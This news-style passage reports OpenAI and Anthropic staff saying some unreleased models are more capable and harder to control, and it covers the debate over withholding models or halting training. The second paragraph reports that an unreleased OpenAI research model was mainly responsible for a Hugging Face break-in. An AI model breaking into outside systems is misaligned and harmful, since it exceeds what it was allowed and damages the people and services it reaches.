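### Models that may never be released

By late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some of their unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions, according to Exame. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had decided to do either for its whole next generation of models, and OpenAI released a new everyday model in ChatGPT that same week.

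A company that keeps a model off the market gives up sales, but that doesn't prove it puts safety first. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk, and the Hugging Face break-in supports this. The model mainly responsible for the break-in had never been released, and OpenAI was using it only for research. A company can also use a withheld model to build the next one, and may even move faster because it doesn't have to run its best system for the public.
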